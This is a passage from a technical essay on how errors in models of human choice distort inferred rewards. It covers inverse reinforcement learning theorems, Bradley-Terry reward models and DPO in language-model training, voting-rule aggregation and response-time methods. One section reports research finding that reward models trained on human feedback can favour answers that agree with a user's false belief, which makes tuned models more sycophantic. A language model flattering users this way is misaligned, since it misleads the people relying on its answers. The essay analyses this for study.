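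With the right discount factor, this freedom is harmless. Rewards of 901 and −1,000 would also fit her behaviour and make going out worth 1. Potential shaping always cancels out exactly at the discount factor the observer uses, but it leaves a difference at any other. If the shaped amounts are large enough in either direction, two reward functions can fit the behaviour equally well and rank policies in almost opposite orders, so any single answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

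An observer who overlooks a person's false beliefs about the environment can make a similar mistake. Suppose a floor is so slippery that a step to the right takes a person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Reward function A gives 1 for any rightward movement and −1 for any leftward one. Reward function B gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each right diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for a step to the right and 0 for a step up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where people move only in the direction they step, A and B are exact opposites. If Alice has reward function B and wrongly believes that a dry floor is slippery, she will step right. An observer who assumes she knows the floor is dry will conclude that the step rewards her, when it actually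 gives her −1.

The observer in the discounting example does better if he keeps his wrong discount factor and helps Alice only in situations where he has watched her. Under the logit rule, the action she takes most often in each situation is the best one, both by her own rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 and by the learned rewards with a factor of 0.89. But he could have found that action by counting her choices, without inferring any rewards. People usually learn a reward function so that they can plan in new situations, where they have no observed actions to copy.

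### Small errors of any kind

Skalse and Abate also ask what happens if Alice's action probabilities differ slightly from the model's in some unspecified way, as they may when an observer estimates her policy from a limited sample. They prove that the learned reward is off by at most ε under all changes of size δ exactly when, in the model, reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. No continuous model has this property for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0.

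This is because a chooser can be nearly indifferent between options. If Alice prefers 20 °C to 18 °C by 0.001, with β = 1, she picks 20 °C in 50.025% of trials. If she prefers 18 °C by the same amount, she picks 20 °C in 49.975% of trials. The two reward functions are exact opposites, at distance 1, yet a tiny error in the observed frequency can lead us to infer one instead of the other. Excluding reward functions with tiny values doesn't help, because we could add 100 to the reward for both temperatures and get the same behaviour.

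As with the heating program, the harm depends on whether Alice is almost indifferent or merely careless. If she is almost indifferent, the wrong temperature barely harms her, and the distance is large only because it measures the harm as a share of how much is at stake for her.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach conclusions that are both more pessimistic and more hopeful. They describe the reward function by a parameter θ, which may be one number or several. They measure the gap between the model and the person by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which is zero when the two are the same.

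Their negative theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any finite set of demonstrations and any ε above zero. There is always a possible demonstrator who diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation and for every reward function, but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. Every recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take. The construction gives an error in θ of about half its range or more. The published theorem gives a stronger bound, with the squared error above half of the largest possible squared distance between two parameters. That bound can't be right when the inferred θ is in the middle of its range, because the squared error is then at most a quarter of the largest squared distance.

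Hong and colleagues' example resembles a thermostat dial that runs from 0 to 1. A person with θ near 0 likes low settings, and one with θ near 1 likes high settings. The observer assumes logit noise, but people with θ below 0.001 actually give settings in a minuscule interval around 1 a billion times the weight that logit noise implies. The observer sees one choice, at exactly 1, and infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0. The interval is so narrow that the person hardly ever chooses a setting in it, so the model stays close to her actual behavior, and a real record of her choices would hardly ever include the one that misleads the observer. Hong and colleagues concede that the case is contrived.

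Their positive theorem requires the likelihood to have a sharp peak. More precisely, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, as a function of θ, by at least some constant c everywhere. The expected squared error then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\text{person}\,\Vert\,\text{model})\big]$$

where θ* is the true parameter, θ̂ is the inferred one, and the right-hand side averages the divergence D at θ* over the situations that the person actually visits. The true parameter can fit her behaviour worse than the best-fitting one by at most this average divergence. If the peak is sharp, everything that fits almost as well must be nearby. For small mistakes about probabilities, the divergence grows with the square of the mistake, so the error in θ grows at most roughly in proportion to the mistake itself.

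The guarantee weakens as c shrinks. For a single logit choice between two options whose utility gap is θ, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of picking the better one. This curvature is about 25 times smaller at p = 99% than at p = 50%, so easy choices give a much weaker guarantee than hard ones. If the likelihood has a ridge, like the one that affected the estimates from sixty gambles, c is close to zero and the bound is useless.

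In some environments the condition fails. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so raising θ makes going up first less attractive and then more attractive. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has established how often the condition holds. They also point out that the theorem assumes the data determine a unique reward function, which is rarely true.

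Hong and colleagues derive further bounds for particular biases. If the observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the person uses γ₂, the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)}\,\lvert\gamma_1-\gamma_2\rvert$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and R<sub>max</sub> the largest reward. The bound shrinks to zero with the mistake, but it is very loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500, which rules out almost nothing.

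Their experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. In three simulated grids, a walker could stop at a nearby square with a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a reward of 3, and each step had a 30% chance of going astray. Some walkers underestimated that risk and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed neither bias and had to infer only the reward at the goal. The error in that inference grew no faster than the divergence between the observer's model and the walker's actual behavior. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game, where the observer inferred the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

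Ten people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten, then gave the observer models that mixed this policy with a near-perfect pilot in different proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately as the share of the human policy increased. This is reassuring about models that improve by moving directly towards the true human policy, but it is weaker evidence about models that are slightly wrong in other ways. The researchers also treated the average of ten people as one person.

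### One β for every kind of feedback

A wrong β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's theorem because the observer has unlimited data, all generated with a single β, and can rescale the rewards. Real programs often lack all three conditions. They may have five answers from each person, and they may combine demonstrations with *comparisons*, in which the person says which of two routes she prefers. If she makes more errors when demonstrating than when comparing, no single rescaling of the rewards can correct for both error rates.

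Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, compare the common practice of setting β to 1 with fitting it separately for each kind of feedback. They fit β by asking people to pursue four known reward functions and collecting five responses for each. Their simulated people walk on grids with tiles of four colours, and a program infers how rewarding each colour is. All candidate reward functions have the same size, so rescaling the rewards can't compensate for a wrong β.

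When the simulated people chose very noisily, the fitted β did about as well as the true β, and the default did much worse. Fitting β also helped with some biases that the logit rule doesn't describe. In one test, the demonstrators were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moment of an experience. The table gives the *regret*, which is 0 if the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random.

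| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Logit with fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| The true model, including both biases | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Fitting β did not help when the chooser was too optimistic. An optimist's apparent β varied considerably between reward functions, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one.

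Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when β is uncertain. Suppose Alice picks an option that is worse for her by 2. The logit rule gives this a probability of 45% if β is 0.1, 12% if β is 1, and two in a billion if β is 10. An observer who assumes β = 10 will almost rule out her true reward function after one such mistake, while one who assumes 0.1 will just learn slowly. They also state that if she never makes a mistake, her true reward function fits her choices best whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the logit formula, and the claim is false in general, because a reward function with a wider gap between the options fits faultless choices even better.

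The advice has an exception when the program decides what to ask. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A program that assumed β = 1 for both underrated comparisons and asked for too many poor demonstrations. Using the correct values to pick the questions made a large difference. Even when β is the same for both, its value affects which type of question is better. A demonstration is a choice among many options, so a precise person reveals a lot by giving one. A careless person will often demonstrate something uninformative, and the program then learns more by asking her to choose between two well-chosen routes.

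In a study with seven people, the controls for demonstrations were slippery and the comparisons were easy. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The method assumes that people can pursue a reward someone else has given them. Like Shah and colleagues' program, it also assumes that they err in the same way when they pursue their own.

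### When a biased person reveals more

If the observer does know how a person errs, her errors can help him infer her reward. One example is the overoptimistic walker who heads past a hole towards the reward she prefers. *Human irrationality* contains a more realistic example, in which a simulated driver merges into traffic. She has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed, and she plans a limited number of steps ahead. The program inferring her reward function knows how far ahead she plans.

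| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to her true reward function | Similarity of the estimated rewards to the true ones (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The program assigned each of the four candidate reward functions a probability of 25% before it observed the driver. A far-sighted driver merges between two cars whatever her reward function is, so observing her leaves those probabilities unchanged. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, which reveals how much she values speed.

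The paper also proves that, for any number of candidate reward functions, there are problems in which a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about her reward but a logit chooser's policy reveals it completely. One situation and two actions are enough because, as with Alice's temperatures, only the choices of someone who errs reveal how far apart the rewards of the two actions are. In 20 random environments, every kind of irrationality tested made inference easier than perfect rationality did at some strength, except a mixture of loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity to reward. At other strengths, the biases that helped often made inference harder.

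When the program instead assumed logit noise and the person had some other bias, it would often have done better to keep its initial beliefs and ignore her behaviour. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than four steps away. The program then infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her. In many cases, the program needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. Even a program that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than one that assumed logit noise.

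### Why the worst cases and the averages differ

The pessimistic theorems put no limit on the reward for any step, and a model loses the guarantee if there is even one counterexample. The counterexample about going out needed rewards of 891 and −1,000 that almost cancel. If the observer knows that no reward is larger than 10, the same mistake about the discount factor changes the value of going out from 1 to somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. If he knows that only the evening matters to Alice, the mistake changes nothing. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that a wrong discount factor can be harmless when the reward function rewards a single step.

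The observers in Hong and colleagues' experiments had this kind of knowledge. They had to infer only one number, and nothing else in the reward function could shift to compensate for a wrong model. A program that must learn thousands of numbers is closer to the setting of the theorems, unless its prior makes huge, cancelling rewards improbable.

The size of the mistake in the model also matters. Hong and colleagues found small errors in the learned reward when the model was close to the person, but their bound gives no guarantee when the model is far off. The simulations in *Human irrationality* included strong biases that the logit rule describes badly, and the results were poor on average.

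Restricting the reward function replaces an assumption about Alice's errors with one about her wants, which can also be wrong. Suppose the evening is worth 5 to her and the tired morning after it is worth −4. At a discount factor of 0.9, going out is worth 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. An observer who assumes that only evenings matter will infer an evening reward of 1.4 and predict her weekday choices perfectly. On a Friday, when she can sleep late and avoid the tired morning, going out is worth 5 to her, but the observer will still value it at 1.4.

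## The noise model inside language-model training

Developers of language models fit reward functions with many unknown parameters. They show people, usually called *raters*, a prompt and two answers, and ask which answer is better. They use these choices to train a reward model that scores any answer to any prompt, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The scores depend on the reward model's assumptions about the raters' errors.

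### Fitting scores to pairs of answers

The most common training objective, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is based on the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. For each record of a choice, the training program computes the loss

$$\log\left(1+e^{-[r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})]}\right)$$

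This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logit rule with β = 1 gives to the rater's choice. Minimizing the total loss therefore finds the scores that make the raters' choices most likely.

Each record pushes the score of the chosen answer up and the score of the rejected one down. The size of the push is the probability the model gave the opposite choice, so a surprising label has more effect than an expected one. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the pushes balance when the model also predicts 60%, at a score gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

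The formula has no term for the rater or for the difficulty of the question, so it applies the same noise level to a doctor who checks a medical answer line by line and to someone who skims two essays at the end of a shift.

### What a 60% vote is worth

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, the raters are careful (β = 1) and the answers are nearly equal in quality, and the reward model's fitted gap of 0.405 is correct. On the second, the raters are careless (β = 0.2) and the answers differ much more. The true gap is 0.405/0.2, or about 2.03, but the reward model still learns 0.405.

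The error matters when the developers train the language model. They usually maximize the average score minus a penalty, which is κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's answers and the original model's. The best solution changes the odds of giving A rather than B by a simple factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{[r(A)-r(B)]/\kappa}$$

If the original model gives A and B equally often and κ = 1, the trained model will give A 60% of the time on both prompts. With the true gaps, it would give A 60% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second.

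A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an improvement on one can make another worse. Suppose a change in style would raise the chance of the better answer by 30 percentage points on the first prompt and lower it by 10 points on the second. The change gains 0.3 × 0.405 = 0.122 and loses 0.041 by the fitted scores, so training favours it. But the loss on the second prompt is 0.203 in the raters' true utilities, so the change leaves them worse off overall.

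*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The formula for the new odds links each score gap to a change in the language model's behaviour, so DPO can replace the gap in the Bradley-Terry loss with κ times the logarithm of that change (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). DPO still assumes β = 1 for everyone.

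### Three reasons for a split vote

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. Someone who asks for advice on a tax form may want a short answer, and someone else may want every exception. The table gives three explanations of the same 60% vote, assuming that the raters' utilities have a common unit.

| Why 60% prefer A | True average gap in favour of A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
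| The answers are nearly equal and the raters are careful | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| A is clearly better but the raters are careless | 2.03 | 0.405 |
| Nobody errs, but 60% gain 1 from A and 40% lose 5 | −1.4 | 0.405 |

In the last case, even the sign is wrong. Fang and colleagues observe that the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement, whatever its cause, only by shrinking the gap between scores. Such disagreement is common, and they cite four recent datasets with several raters per question in which raters split on a substantial share of the comparisons. Their model gives each answer a variance as well as an average score, but it needs ratings of single answers to fix the unit of measurement.

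### Pooling raters who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem *hidden context*. A rater's choice depends on something the reward model has no information about, such as who she is or what she wants the answer for. They show that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a score from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

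A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. It assumes unlimited data and lets each answer to a prompt have any score. At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each answer balance, so its average predicted win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(y)-r(z)]}}\right]$$

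Here z is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer y, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher fitted score. The proof doesn't assume that raters agree with one another or that any of them follows the logit rule.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, and the same 60% prefer A to C. But if each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. B comes first because everyone prefers it to C. The model also predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

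This may be a good result, because nobody ranks B last, and B is a sensible compromise if the 40% detest A. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics of the rule reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The rule's dependence on which answers are compared is harder to defend. In this example, B beats A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Developers usually draw the answers from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of C for reasons unrelated to the raters, so the winner can change even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

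Raters could also exploit the rule, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns. If the 60% in the example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first.

Many developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to *Copeland's*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Answer A then comes first, but a 51% vote counts as much as a 99% vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO has no theory of whose preferences count, so DPO doesn't avoid the choice of a voting rule either.

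Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide spread is a sign of hidden context, and developers can then favor answers that few people would dislike. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a separate reward function for each new person from a few of their choices.

Pairwise choices pooled across raters cannot show what types of rater there are. If half of all raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it also does if all six possible rankings are equally common. Yet B is the favourite of a third of raters in the second population and of none in the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three answers. Several pairwise choices by the same rater can supply such a ranking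 if the dataset records who made each choice.

### When no single score fits

The Borda result describes the best-fitting scores, which may still fit badly. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of choices favour the first answer over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. Alice's choices of room temperature had the same frequencies when the record omitted her activity. Each two-thirds majority implies a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The gaps from the first answer through the others and back to the first must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08. The reward model fits best when it gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

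Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the network's internal representation of the answers omits differences that matter to raters. *Agreement cost* arises when no scores could fit the preferences that remain visible in that representation. A richer representation reduces embedding loss but can expose more preference cycles, which increase agreement cost. The researchers found this pattern in simulations and in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Total loss was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size.

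That last finding is weak evidence for keeping representations small. If a richer representation contains everything in a coarser one, the model can still assign the same scores, so its best possible fit can't be worse. In the three-answer example, a richer representation only moves the loss from the first part to the second. Any rise in the total loss must come from the fitting procedure or from limits on the scores.

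A poor fit can also reverse a conclusion about what raters favour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study whether training makes language models more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They construct a case with two answers that agree with the user and two that correct him. If the logit rule were right, the average log-odds in favour of the agreeing answers would equal their average score minus that of the correcting answers. The average log-odds are +0.316, so raters seem to favour agreement, but the average fitted score is 0.066 higher for the correcting answers.

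They present this as a case where the logit curve is wrong but no other curve would help. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94%, and c over b 64%, so their preferences form a cycle. The two measures disagree because of the 98% vote. Its log-odds of 3.9 outweigh the other pairs, although agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones. In the log-odds measure, a lopsided vote implies a large difference in value, whereas the fitted scores depend on how often each answer wins.

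Shapira and colleagues also prove that a close enough fit rules out the reversal. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee that the fitted scores also favour agreement.

### Reliability that varies between raters

If raters want the same things but differ in care, giving each rater her own β improves the model. Suppose careful raters choose the better answer to a question 80% of the time and careless raters choose it 57% of the time. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.28, so the careful raters' β is about five times the careless raters'. The comparison works because both groups answered the same question.

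Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make β depend on a rater's age, education, familiarity with language models and other traits. They fix the weight of one trait in advance to set the unit. Their program alternates between improving the scores and improving the weights. They applied it to 42,306 pairs of answers from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 raters from 75 countries.

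The estimated β was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for raters somewhat familiar with language models than for the baseline familiarity group. It was 0.08 lower for raters unsure whether they had used a language model directly, and only 0.009 higher for raters fluent in English. All these differences were statistically significant.

It is less clear that they measure care. The model gives everyone the same reward function, so a group with unusual tastes will look unreliable even if its members choose thoughtfully. It could even assign a negative β to a minority that consistently likes what the majority rejects. Older raters may be more careful, or their tastes may be closer to the whole group's.

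Liu, Lu and Sun then used the fitted scores to pick the best of 20 to 128 answers to a prompt. When the picks were scored by another reward model, picking by a cautious lower estimate of the score did better than picking by the score itself in 17 of 20 comparisons. Both methods used the same fitted scores, so the test supports caution about uncertain scores but doesn't show how much the varying β helped.

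These estimates of β depend on the rater but not on the prompt. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes later work in which a rater's β also varies between types of prompt, since the same person may judge recipes well and code badly. Comparing raters can show which of them judge code better than others. But if everyone's β is lower on prompts about code, choices alone aren't enough to distinguish this from smaller differences in quality between the answers.

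### Discounting labels that look biased

A low β represents carelessness, but not a pull towards the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues looked for such a pull in public reward models trained on human choices. For each question, the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scored of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Part of the difference in scores may come from a preference for an encouraging tone, which the experiment didn't control for.

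*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β for individual labels that look biased. Another language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The training program then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The rule looks at the chosen answer rather than the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps a high β.

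The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to elicit 29 biases. They paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these labels with β adjusted this way answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 1, the model answered only 1.8% correctly, and other fixed values did no better.

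Every fixed β failed, as the formula predicts, because changing β for all labels only changes the unit of the scores. With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher score only if the β of the biased labels is less than a third of the β of the correct ones. With five to one, it must be less than a fifth. The method's accuracy in that harder test was 53.5%.

The adjusted rule is better thought of as a way of giving some evidence less weight. Strictly speaking, it is not a noise model, because β depends on which answer the rater chose. Suppose the correct answer is better by 1, and β is 0.8 if she picks it and 0.2 if she picks the biased one. The formula then gives her a 69% chance of picking the correct answer and a 45% chance of picking the biased one, which add up to 114%.

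The judge therefore has to supply the knowledge of what counts as a mistake, because Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the choices can't provide it. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Every question had a known best answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge and a rater disagree about taste. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer.

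### When the order of answers is enough

The Bradley-Terry model is simple, needs only one label per comparison and, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. This is perhaps partly because the scores are often in the right order even when their sizes are wrong. That can happen, for example, when half of the raters are careful (β = 1) and half are careless (β = 0.2), but all want the same thing.

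| True gap | Careful raters pick the better answer | Careless raters pick it | All raters | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 52% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 2.03 | 88% | 60% | 74% | 1.06 |
| 5.00 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1.83 |

The fitted gaps are too small, and the largest shrinks the most, but their signs and order are correct. The same is true of any mixture of raters with positive β, as long as every question gets the same mixture.

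The order can still be wrong if some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose all raters would, on reflection, rank answer A above B and B above C, but A is long and technical. They pick A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 95%. These frequencies satisfy moderate transitivity, as people's choices often do. If all pairs appear equally often, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first even though most raters pick A over B.

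A correct order is enough for some uses of the scores but not others. In *best-of-N* selection, a program draws N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so only the order matters. If the language model gives A and B equally often, the better of two draws is A 75% of the time, whether the gap is 0.405 or 2.03. When training includes a penalty for departing from the original model, the size of the gap also matters. The trained model gave A 60% of the time with the smaller gap and 88% with the larger one.

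The sizes of the scores matter whenever developers add up scores from different prompts, combine a helpfulness score with a safety score, or weigh a better answer against the extra computing time it takes. Rescaling the scores so that every prompt has the same spread would remove the effect of carelessness, but it would also give a choice between two greetings the same weight as a choice between two medical instructions.

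## Data that help to separate noise from utility

An analyst who has only choices must make assumptions about error. Other kinds of data can replace some of these assumptions, though each kind needs assumptions of its own. The analyst can time Alice's answers, let her say that she cannot tell, have her rate options one at a time, repeat a question, or attach a price to an option.

### Response times

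People take longer to decide when the options are close. Psychologists have found this when people judge which of two numbers is larger and when they choose a favourite colour. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites similar evidence from outside the laboratory, such as journal editors taking longer over papers of borderline quality.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who showed that choice frequencies alone can't reveal even the order of two utilities when errors may be lopsided, prove that response times can sometimes reveal it. Suppose that on each trial x seems better to Alice than y by some amount v, which varies from trial to trial and averages to the true utility gap. She picks x if v is positive and y if it is negative, and she answers faster the further v is from zero. Let p be the share of trials in which she picks x. Of those picks, she makes a share F<sub>x</sub>(t)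 within t seconds, and F<sub>y</sub>(t) is the same for her picks of y. The theorem is that x must be at least as good as y if

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad\text{for every } t$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes this easier to read. The left side becomes the share of all trials that end in a pick of y within t seconds, and the right side becomes the same share for x. So if we stopped the clock at any moment, x would have to be level or ahead. A pick within t seconds means that the margin exceeded some amount m, so x must seem better by more than m at least as often as y does, for every m. The average of v is

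$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(v>m)-P(v<-m)\big]\,dm$$

and the condition ensures that the bracket is never negative. The analyst doesn't need to know how long Alice takes at any particular margin.

The draughty room shows how this prevents a false conclusion. There, 20 °C was better than 18 °C by 0.1, but Alice picked 18 in 80% of trials, by a margin of 0.4, and 20 in the other 20%, by a margin of 2.1. If she takes 1/m seconds when the margin is m, she needs 2.5 seconds to pick 18 and about half a second to pick 20. To infer that 18 is better, the analyst needs F<sub>20</sub>(t) to be at most four times F<sub>18</sub>(t) at every t. This condition fails because after one second Alice has made all her picks of 20 and none of her picks of 18. The reverse condition also fails, because she has picked 18 more often by the end, so the analyst draws no conclusion. If he knew the 1/m rule, he could convert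 each time into a margin and calculate the true gap, since 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 2.1 = −0.1.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the test detects that x is better whenever it is, provided that errors are symmetric and close calls take longer. This includes versions of probit and logit, for which the result also holds when response times have independent random variation. Yet in one dataset of food choices, which Benkert and colleagues mention, only slightly more than 60% of the choices revealed a preference. The rest may not have done so because errors were asymmetric, samples were small, or response times depended on something besides how close the options were in utility.

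Researchers have also used the response-time condition to revisit old disputes about gambles. Bhatia and Loomes showed by simulation that noise alone could produce the common ratio effect. Benkert and colleagues cite later work that applied the condition and concluded that the effect reflects people's preferences. They also cite evidence that a sizable fraction of choices that violate transitivity reveal real preferences.

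These conclusions assume that a given margin produces the same speed whichever option wins. If Alice accepts a preset temperature by reflex, her quick picks of it don't indicate a large margin. Benkert and colleagues suggest repeating the test under several assumed differences in speed and drawing a conclusion only if it holds under all of them. An analyst who pools people must also account for some of them answering everything quickly. For this, Benkert and colleagues propose dividing each person's response time by the time that person takes to answer a neutral question, such as one about their background.

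Response times can also help infer preferences when defaults influence choices. Suppose one version of a form pushes people towards option A and another pushes them towards B. Benkert and colleagues assume that the two versions would push an indifferent person equally hard, and show that response times can then reveal what share of people really prefer each option. They tested this on an experiment that also had a neutral version, and their prediction came very close to the choices people made in that version. The assumption of equal pushes is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it determines which choices count as distorted.

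### Predicting choices from response times

If errors are symmetric, the analyst can also rank options that Alice has never compared with each other. Suppose she has compared 18 °C and 20 °C separately with 16 °C, and preferred each to 16. Because errors are symmetric, the apparent margin exceeds the true gap in exactly half of all trials, and those trials are her fastest picks of the better option. The response time by which she has picked the better option in half of all trials therefore corresponds to the true gap. If that time is shorter for 20 against 16 than for 18 against 16, the gap is larger for 20, so she prefers 20 to 18.

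With common-shape noise, the analyst can use response times to predict how often she will pick 20 over 18, without knowing that her errors are normal. Suppose her utilities for 16, 18 and 20 are the usual 0, 0.6 and 1.2, with σ = 1. When choosing between 18 and 16, she has picked 18 in half of the trials by the time that corresponds to a margin of 0.6. When choosing between 20 and 16, she has picked 20 in 72.6% of the trials by that same time, which is exactly how often she picks 20 over 18.

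In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested both predictions on choices between lotteries. In one dataset, 60 people faced 20 pairs of lotteries 12 times in each of four conditions. In the other, 30 people faced ten pairs 20 times each. The researchers used comparisons with one reference lottery to predict choices between the rest. The response-time ranking predicted 76% of choices correctly in one dataset and 72% in the other, compared with 60% and 59% for the best of four standard models.

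The standard models also assumed a particular curve for the utility of money, so response times may not account for the whole advantage. A comparison with a simpler method, which ranks the lotteries by how often each was chosen over the reference, would have been useful. The advantage disappeared for predicting exact choice frequencies, which requires common-shape noise. A standard model had a smaller average error in each dataset, but it was a different model each time, and the difference in the smaller dataset was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

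### Response times in reward learning

Machine-learning researchers usually assume a more specific account of how decisions take time, the *drift-diffusion model*. Alice keeps a running total of her impressions of two options. The total drifts towards the better one at a rate equal to the utility gap Δu, and it also wanders at random. She answers when the total reaches a level a in favour of either option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the standard formulas for her choices and her average response time:

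$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\,\Delta u}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(a\,\Delta u)}{\Delta u}$$

The first is the logit rule with β = 2a, so someone who waits for more evidence looks more rational. The table sets a = 1, and its last column uses Sawarni and colleagues' results on the precision of the two kinds of estimate.

| Utility gap | Picks the better option | Average time | Untimed choices that one timed choice is worth |
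|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 7 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

As the utility gap grows from 2 to 3, her accuracy can hardly improve, but her average response time falls by almost a third. Response times therefore add the most information on easy questions, where choices alone are weak evidence of the gap's size.

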